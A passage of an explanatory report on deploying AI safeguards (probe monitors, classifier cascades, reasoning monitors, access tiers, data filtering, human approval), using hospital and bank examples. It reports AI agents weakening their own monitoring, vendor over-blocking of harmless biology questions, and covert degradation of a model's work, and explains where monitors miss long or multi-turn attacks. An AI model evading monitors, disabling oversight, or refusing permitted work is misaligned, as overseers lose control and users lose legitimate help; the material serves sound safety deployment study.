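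How a probe combines tokens matters a lot when the input is long. Kramár's team tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them surrounded by very large amounts of computer code. One probe averaged over the whole input, so a few suspicious tokens had almost no effect on its score. Another averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

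| Test | Whole-input probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long inputs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks in short requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
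| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The whole-input probe would have looked acceptable in tests that used only short requests. A variant that kept only the highest-scoring single tokens made the opposite error, flagging 82% of harmless long inputs. A patient's record can also be long, with one line that matters, so a hospital should test any monitor on complete records. These figures come from test sets, but the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

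### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Even the ten-token probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. A cascade reduces this number by using a monitor that needs little compute to screen every request, then passing its alarms to one that needs more. In the example with 100 dangerous responses, if a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain.

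Real classifiers are less independent than this, because they tend to misclassify the same responses. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe is therefore a good addition to a separate classifier, and it also takes little compute.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a small language model trained as a classifier. The final score weights the probe and the classifier nearly equally. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

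The next table compares this design with the three that led up to it. The amount of computation is relative to the oldest design, and the last column is based on paid testers' attempts to get detailed answers about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
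| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first published version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The clearest improvement since then is the lower cost. The ranking of the four designs by weaknesses discovered is less certain because the counts are small (13, 2, 5 and 1) and the designs protected different models.

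A flag rate of 0.05% is 500 alarms per million responses, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, which is a twentieth of the rate in the invented example. We can't tell from the flag rate alone how many of the 500 alarms were correct. If only 100 responses in a million were dangerous, at most a fifth of the alarms could be correct.

In Google's cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases at both ends of its scale and passes the uncertain ones in the middle to a language model. At one setting, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

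None of these results shows how well a probe would detect a wrong dose in a hospital. Used alone, the Anthropic probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, and such false alarms would be a nuisance on a ward.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor can also read the intermediate steps that many models write out. Suppose the bank's agent writes that a supplier's account number has changed and that it will skip the confirmation call to save time. The payment may look normal, but a monitor that reads these steps can hold it.

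Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives reasons to expect that models will do so less often. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

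Lindsey's team is therefore putting more effort into monitors that inspect activations directly. A probe gives a score for one kind of problem, chosen in advance. Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which could in principle reveal problems that nobody had trained a probe to find. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A bank that uses a closed model also depends on the vendor to run these tools.

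Another approach is to ask the model about the conversation it has just had. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and the model reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The calculations for the conversation are still in memory, so the only extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few tokens.

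Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Harm that both methods overlooked does not count as a miss, because the classifier was the standard of comparison. The false-alarm rate is as high as in the invented example, so the method is better suited to sorting conversations for human review than to blocking them. Since June 2026, its use for this purpose has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

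Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve as the models do, because the same model produces the output and checks it. Relying on one model is also a drawback for a deployer worried about accidental errors, because a model that misread a child's weight may well misread it again when it checks the order.

### Watching whole sequences of actions

Some harm is visible only across several steps. The bank's agent might update a supplier's phone number, change its account number and then pay an overdue invoice. Each action is routine, but together they match a common fraud in which the call to confirm the new account number goes to the thief. A policy engine can block this sequence if someone has written a rule for it. A monitor that reads the whole record may also detect sequences that nobody anticipated.

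The published results suggest that filters work better when they read more text at once, but still miss many cases. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt when Anthropic's classifier read requests and responses together. In Google's tests, however, the ten-token probe's miss rate was about three times as high for attacks that built up over several turns as for attacks in short requests.

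Long tasks also bring more false alarms if the monitor judges every step separately. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one. A bank would do better to set its threshold using completed tasks and count false alarms per task.

### What happens after an alarm

A deployer has to decide in advance what an alarm will trigger. The main options are:

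- Block the response or tool call. The agent can then try something else.
- Hold it in a queue while another check runs. This suits payments, which can usually wait.
- Hand the case to a person, with the evidence that caused the alarm.
- Switch to a simpler system, such as a less capable model or an ordinary order form.
- Stop the agent and withdraw its access to tools.

The best response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false and how disruptive an interruption would be. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, a bank can still hold a payment for ten minutes, but a hospital can hardly shut down a ward's assistant each time.

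When Anthropic's classifiers detect a request to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice (Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions (Toohey, 2026, *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*).

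Many of these switches were false alarms that Anthropic had knowingly accepted. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Even the question "What is protein?" caused a switch, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the new model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some harmless uses.

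Switching also affects work outside the restricted fields. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, draws on Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, by 5.1 points, although the tasks were unrelated to cyberattacks.

If a hospital built its medication assistant on such a model, some questions about drugs might look like restricted biology. A fallback model, perhaps one the hospital had never tested, would then draft the order. The hospital would need to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main model and log which model wrote each draft.

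### Delay and half-finished work

A monitor prevents harm only if the alarm and the action taken on it both come in time. A probe can score each token as the model writes it, so the software can cut off a response partway through. Self-assessment starts once the response is complete, which is soon enough to investigate a suspicious customer but too late to stop a payment that has already gone out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats monitoring after the fact separately from interventions that block when it describes how the company monitors its own use of its models.

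The bank can hold each payment until every check has finished, but in the hospital the delay may itself be dangerous. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly, so an alarm about an order for them has to reach someone who can deal with it within minutes.

Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm. Suppose the hospital's system lets an agent replace one blood thinner with another. If an alarm stops the agent after it cancels the old order but before it enters the new one, the patient gets neither drug. If the agent enters the new order first, the patient may get both. The safest design is for the record system to treat the replacement as a single change, made completely or not at all.

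A batch of payments is harder to treat this way, because the bank may be unable to recall those it has already sent. If the agent stops after 120 of 200 payments and someone restarts the whole batch, 120 suppliers may be paid twice. Engineers usually prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference, so that the payment system rejects repeats. An emergency stop should also produce a list of what the agent has finished, what it has left undone and what is uncertain, because a person will have to take over.

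Monitors can also fail. A bank can hold payments until the monitor works again. A hospital can shut off the assistant's drafts, but clinicians then need enough practice to write orders safely without it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine tasks. A monitor's settings should therefore be out of the agent's reach.

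### Noticing gradual change

A system can get worse without any single output setting off an alarm. Engineers call this drift. A hospital may start to admit sicker patients, suppliers may change the layout of their invoices, or the vendor may change the model. (Regulators require monitoring after approval for some medical products, but a deployer has reason to do it anyway.)

Operators can detect drift by asking the model the same test questions at regular intervals. Suppose a hospital has 500 questions with known answers, and the assistant gets 475 right in one month and 459 in the next. The fall from 95% to 91.8% could be partly chance, but the hospital can learn more by checking which answers changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 650 comparisons, so the hospital should investigate.

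Fixed questions can't detect a change in the patients, so the hospital has to audit a random sample of real drafts, including those that raised no alarm. Auditing also shows what the monitor misses. But measuring rare errors takes a large sample. If a pharmacist checks 300 random drafts and finds no mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At 2,000 drafts a day, that would be 20 wrong orders a day. In the example with 100 dangerous responses in a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

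Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by also sampling drafts that scored just below the alarm threshold. When they estimate the overall error rate, they have to keep these drafts separate from the random sample because they chose them for being suspicious. For the military tool, auditors have to read all the original reports behind each summary they sample.

The number of alarms is also a useful signal. If a ward usually gets about 22 a day, some variation is normal, but 45 in one day would suggest that the patients, the model or the monitor had changed.

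Deployers should also arrange for the vendor to tell them when it changes the model, and have their software record the model version with every answer. A pinned version, which the vendor agrees not to change during use, removes one source of drift, but the agreement may not cover the safeguards around the model. In July 2026 users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, outside testers found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

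A vendor can change a model's behaviour without any visible sign. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's description of measures against requests for help developing advanced language models. The company planned to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user, by altering prompts, steering activations or making small changes to the weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer Willison (2026) noted two days after the launch that Anthropic had apologised following protests and said it would make the safeguards visible.

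A hospital or bank would rarely have made such a request. But neither could have detected a hidden change from the model's name or version number, so both should repeat their tests on a schedule as well as after every announced change. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines needs to watch only its own updates and changes in its patients.

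## Restricting who can use which model

Filters and monitors work from the text of a request, but honest and dishonest people can send the same text. A request for a working attack on a bank's payment software might come from the bank's security tester or from a thief. Access restriction uses facts that are not in the text: who is asking, for what purpose, which of the model's abilities they may use, and on which data. Vendors mostly control the abilities, and deployers mostly control the data.

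The restrictions come in layers, and a request has to pass every layer in use:

- Identity: a login or digital key ties the request to a particular person or program.
- Purpose: the user's organisation states in advance what it will do with the model.
- Tier: the vendor relaxes its safeguards for users it has vetted.
- Model variant: the vendor supplies a more capable or less restricted model to some customers only.
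- Records: the deployer's software limits which documents the model can retrieve for this user.
- Network: the model runs on machines that outsiders cannot reach.

A user's purpose is the hardest thing to check, because a person with a valid login can lie about it. Vendors therefore ask for declarations of purpose backed by a contract, and limit access to named users and projects.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity

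Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, while OpenAI opened its tools to a wider group of verified users. Both companies now sort applicants into tiers, which are described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme.

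| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
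| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and models trained for cyber work |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof such as a recognised accreditation, and every applicant must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify a bank for that tier.

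In both programmes, after a customer is approved, an administrator generally still has to switch the access on for particular users or projects. A bank can therefore give its security team looser safeguards and leave its payment agent under the standard ones. Neither company allows a customer to pass the access on to outsiders without separate permission.

A model may refuse a request because of a filter around it or because of its own training. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that this made little difference for the most sensitive requests. On a test of advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test covers work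 that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red, so it does not show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. The variant did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the variant sometimes writing shorter reports.

The effect of an access tier also depends on the model version. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards, so a team that upgrades may have requests refused that the older model accepted. The strongest variant, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands.

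### What the vendor keeps, and how it withdraws access

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review automated alarms. Some organisations have an exemption. OpenAI handles data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak does not entitle a customer to have nothing stored. This matters for a hospital's security team, because prompts it writes while testing the record system could contain real patients' details unless it uses invented patients.

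Anthropic can restrict or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the developer console, an organisation that exceeds the user limit for its tier also automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

OpenAI's contract for cyber access allows it to suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately. If anyone uses the credentials in breach of the terms, which seems to include a thief using a stolen key, the customer must also cover claims by third parties, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Separate terms for government users permit only defensive work.

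### Vetted access for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations access to OpenAI's ordinary models for purposes including clinical work, vaccine development and genomics. Applicants confirm that they have controls against misuse by insiders, such as a named person who oversees access, and agree to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI also offers a family of life sciences models in two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier covers frontier biology and includes a newer model. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly even though the work is more routine, perhaps because it vets Research users more thoroughly.

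Anthropic has moved more slowly. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus models in August 2026, because the stronger Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. The company was setting up a programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The life-sciences software firm IntuitionLabs says Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is invitation-only. Cyber approval does not unblock biology questions for a hospital, because it relaxes only the cyber safeguards.

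### Wrongful exclusion, misuse and stolen keys

Restrictions also shut out people with good reasons for access. Many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. IntuitionLabs reports that a classifier update in August 2026 led Anthropic's software to divert about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Many of the earlier diversions were probably unnecessary, unless the update also lets more harmful requests through.

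Eligibility rules bar independent testers from applying for the red-team tier at either company, however skilled they are. Anthropic will consider a firm without an accreditation or similar proof only after it has been in business for a year.

The broadest known exclusion followed a government order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The ban has since ended. Any hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its assistant that day and would have needed another model or a paper procedure ready.

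Neither company's programme pages give figures for how often approved users have abused their access or had it stolen. OpenAI says it does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse.

The security rules show which thefts the vendors are trying to prevent. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests, and anyone who copies it can use it. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. If someone steals such a key at a random moment and nobody notices, it works for another three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not accept long-lived keys.

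OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds a list of permitted network addresses, so by default a copied API key does not work from a thief's own computer.

These measures do not stop an approved employee who attacks a system from their own desk. Background checks make this somewhat less likely, and logs make it easier to trace. But the vendor may not be able to tell an authorised test from an unauthorised one, because only the owner of the target system knows whether it gave permission.

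### One question, three sets of records

A hospital has to restrict access to data as well as to models. Suppose three members of staff ask the same assistant which patients have had kidney problems on gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The permissions and numbers in this example are invented.

| User | What the search covers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse on one ward | Current patients on that ward | Two names, with their latest kidney results |
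| Pharmacist for the surgical wards | Drug charts and test results on those wards | Twelve names, with doses and kidney results |
| Researcher | A dataset for one approved study, with codes in place of names | Eight coded cases |

The model and the question are the same each time, and the software around the model makes the difference:

1. The hospital's login system supplies the user's role, ward and approved studies. The software never takes these from the conversation, where anyone can type "I am the pharmacist".
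2. The software works out which records this user may read for this purpose.
3. It searches only those records for passages that bear on the question.
4. It adds the passages to the prompt, and the model writes the answer.
5. It logs who asked and which records it retrieved.

If the software retrieves only the records a user may see, the model cannot copy from the others. Letting the assistant search everything and instructing it to reveal only what each user may see would be simpler, but forbidden records would then be in the prompt, and the model might not follow the instruction. It might name a patient outright, or give something away by replying that it cannot discuss Mr Khan's kidney results. A hidden instruction in another document might also get it to disclose the rest of the record.

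Removing forbidden records after the search protects them but can spoil the answer. Suppose that 40 patients across the hospital match the question and that the software keeps the 15 best matches. If it searches the whole hospital first and then discards everyone outside the nurse's ward, the chance that both of the nurse's patients are among the 15 is

(15/40) × (14/39) ≈ 13%

assuming that the ward has no effect on the ranking. In the other 87% of cases at least one patient is missing, and the nurse has no way of noticing.

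The filter works only if records cannot reach the model by another route. Assistants often connect to a database through their own account, which can read everything, so the hospital has to make each search run with the user's access rights instead. Sharing the pharmacist's conversation with the nurse also shares the records in it, and any memory that the assistant keeps across users can expose records in the same way. Fine-tuning on patient records is worse, because every user gets the same weights and no filter can remove a patient's data from them for a particular user. The hospital should keep such records out of training or limit the resulting model to people who may see all of them.

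Even a perfect filter leaves some privacy risks. A researcher may recognise a patient with a rare disease from coded records. A nurse may look up a neighbour on the ward out of curiosity, and the software cannot distinguish this from a lookup made for care. The log helps detect such lookups if someone reviews it.

### Isolated hosting

A deployer can also run the system on a network that outsiders cannot reach, as armed forces do for classified work. A thief with a stolen password then still needs access to the network, and a misled agent cannot send data outside it. Isolation does not control what each person on the network can see, so a hospital would still need to filter records for each user.

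Isolation can protect outsiders from the model as well. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards bring added risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises security teams to keep these models away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the boundaries regularly.

The more a deployer isolates a model, the less the vendor can see of its use. This is already a problem on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet support the human review Anthropic normally requires. For now, only organisations exempt from data retention can use Anthropic's cyber programme there. Anthropic is preparing a compromise in which eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control.

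### Models that anyone can download

A vendor that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to restrict use. People who download the weights can run the model without an account, and the vendor cannot see their requests or recall their copies. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the vendor has no technical means of enforcing it. Users can also leave out the vendor's filters and fine-tune the model to refuse less.

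When a deployer runs an open model itself, it takes over control of access from the vendor. An order like the one in June would not have interrupted the assistant in Yuksel's hospital, because the hospital runs its own copy of an open model. But if the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient records, it has to guard the weights as carefully as the records.

A deployer that stays independent of vendors by using only open models cannot use models that vendors do not release openly, such as GPT-6 Cyber.

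Restricting a closed model only delays wider access to its dangerous abilities if open models later gain them. The delay is still worthwhile because it gives defenders time to repair flaws. The hospital's limits on patient records do not depend on how capable open models become, because the hospital's own software enforces them whichever model it runs.

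## Human approval before an action

Several of the controls described so far end by passing a case to a person, and in the hospital a clinician must sign every order anyway. The protection this gives depends on how often that person notices a mistake. In studies of clinicians who received wrong automated advice, the share of errors they resisted ranged from about 20% to about 75%.

### What makes approval a real control

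The reviewer has to see evidence, including some from a source other than the model. A pharmacist who sees a draft for 50 mg of morphine beside the patient's weight, kidney results and current drugs can work out that it is wrong. If the screen shows only the draft and the model's reasons, the pharmacist can judge little more than whether the reasons sound sensible. When the bank's agent proposes a payment to a changed account number, the best evidence is a phone call to the supplier on a number the bank had before the invoice arrived.

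The reviewer also needs enough time and skill to use the evidence, and must be free to refuse. A clerk whose manager counts payments released per hour is less free to refuse one. Finally, the reviewer has to be answerable for the decision, which gives them a reason to look closely. But an organisation can abuse this by making someone answerable for decisions they had no time to examine, so that they take the blame without having had any control.

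People can also oversee a system without approving each action. A supervisor can watch it work and step in when something looks wrong, or an auditor can examine a sample of its actions afterwards. If the person responsible is called away, orders that need a pharmacist's approval wait, while a supervised batch of payments keeps going out. An audit cannot stop the actions it examines, but it can reveal how many errors approval and supervision let through. The bank could reasonably use all three, with approval for any payment to a new account, supervision for routine batches under the daily cap, and a weekly audit of both.

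### How many errors get past a reviewer

If a share e of drafts is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the share of drafts that is still wrong after review is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose 2% of the hospital's drafts are wrong and clinicians catch 60% of the errors. Then 0.8% of all drafts get through with an error. If a heavy workload cuts the catch rate to 20%, that share doubles to 1.6%. At 2,000 drafts a day, the number of wrong orders rises from 16 to 32, even though the model and the rule that a clinician must sign haven't changed.

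A better model does not necessarily reduce the errors that get past review. If an update halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but clinicians check less carefully and catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, then 0.8% of drafts still contain an error that nobody catches. Clinicians are likely to check somewhat less carefully, since one who meets one bad draft in 100 has just seen dozens of good ones.

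Careful review also takes a lot of time. At 90 seconds per draft, clinicians would spend 50 hours a day reviewing 2,000 drafts, and requiring a second signature would double that. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of errors, only 0.32% of drafts would get through with an error. The actual rate would probably be higher, because both reviewers read the same draft and the second may sign because the first did.

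Deployers can estimate the share of errors their reviewers catch by planting wrong drafts among the real ones. A hospital that does this needs software that stops any planted order from reaching the pharmacy. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. A reviewer who rejects every draft would catch every error, so the hospital should also count how many correct drafts reviewers reject.

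### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence. The clearest measurement of it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

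| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. More experienced readers did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced then read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. If the hospital's reviewers did no better, between 1.1% and 1.6% of all drafts would pass review with an error.

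The experiment doesn't show how often clinicians on a real ward would catch errors. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI product, and rating a mammogram is harder than noticing a dose that is ten times too high. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists who saw errors less often might have trusted the suggestions even more.

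Clinicians did better with automated readings of heart traces. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which they accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Junior and non-specialist staff are more likely to agree with a wrong output, and people defer more when an output is hard to check.

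None of these three results comes from a study that clearly used a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text could make automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Language models can also explain their suggestions, but explanations from AI systems in general do not consistently reduce automation bias, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

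Trials with language models have mostly tested whether doctors do better with the model than without it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half of them could consult GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and spent 519 seconds per case, compared with 74% and 565 seconds for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

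In the trial, doctors who had the model gained almost nothing from it, even though it did much better than they did. The trial did not test wrong advice, but it illustrates the opposite failure, people failing to use good advice. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling its staff to distrust the assistant may make this failure more common. It needs reviewers who can tell good drafts from bad ones, which they can't do by trusting or distrusting every draft.

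The timing of the advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which an AI system listened to the consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. The researchers found signs that doctors relied too much on the system. A doctor who hears a likely diagnosis early may stop asking the questions that would have ruled it out.

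### When the model checks the clinician

A hospital can reverse the roles, so that the clinician decides and the model looks for mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the company started with fixed rules. Together with other improvements made at the same time, the rules had a large effect, but they could not cover the variety of situations clinicians face in a day. In February 2024 Penda introduced a language model assistant called AI Consult. An audit of 100 random cases was encouraging, but clinicians used the assistant in only about 60% of visits.

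The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. It checks the record at set points in the visit, such as after the clinician has entered the patient's history and examination, so nobody has to remember to consult it. The study, which Penda carried out with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated visits for errors and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These reductions are relative, so if clinicians made treatment errors in 10 visits out of 100, the tool would reduce that to 8.7.

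That is a modest gain per visit, but it comes from real clinics rather than written cases. The doctors rated recorded decisions, so their ratings do not establish that patients recovered faster. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result.

Failures are less dangerous when clinicians write the orders and the model checks them. If the model overlooks an error, the patient is usually no worse off than without the model, whereas a model that drafts orders can introduce errors itself. The risk is false alarms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which wrong alerts led to more prescribing errors overall, presumably because clinicians changed correct orders. The hospital also loses the time that drafting would have saved, so it might have the model draft routine orders but have clinicians write the dangerous ones and the model check them.

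### Making the reviewer decide first

A hospital that wants drafts can still have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the model's. The pharmacist reads the record and enters a dose, and the software then shows the draft. The order goes ahead if the two agree, and otherwise the pharmacist has to look again. Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who saw the suggestion before settling on a rating, the pharmacist makes a first judgement that the draft cannot influence. The pharmacist may still abandon a correct dose after seeing a different one. For the most dangerous drugs, the hospital could send every disagreement to a second person who does not know which answer came from the model.

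If deciding first adds 40 seconds per draft, 2,000 drafts a day take another 22 hours of work, which removes much of the benefit of having an assistant. Limiting the rule to the 200 riskiest orders reduces the extra work to about 2.2 hours a day. The 40 seconds is an invented figure, so a hospital would have to time its own staff. It would also have to use planted errors to test whether staff catch more mistakes when they decide first.

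People defer more when an output is hard to verify, so the screen should show the kidney result and its date next to the dose, instead of a sentence saying that kidney function is normal. Fixed checks on dose and allergy can run before anyone sees the draft, so reviewers can focus on the questions that need judgement. The hospital can also limit how many drafts one person reviews in an hour, and either let the rest wait or have clinicians write those orders without the assistant. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training in AI.

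### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put human approval under far greater time pressure than a hospital ward does. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude was one of the models inside it. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

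If one team of reviewers had handled 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours without a break, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each. The military would have needed about 83 teams working around the clock to give every target two hours.

These figures do not show the actual staffing or how many targets officers had reviewed before the war began. A military usually prepares some of its target list in advance. The pace was slower over a longer period. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about four minutes per target if all of them went through a single queue.

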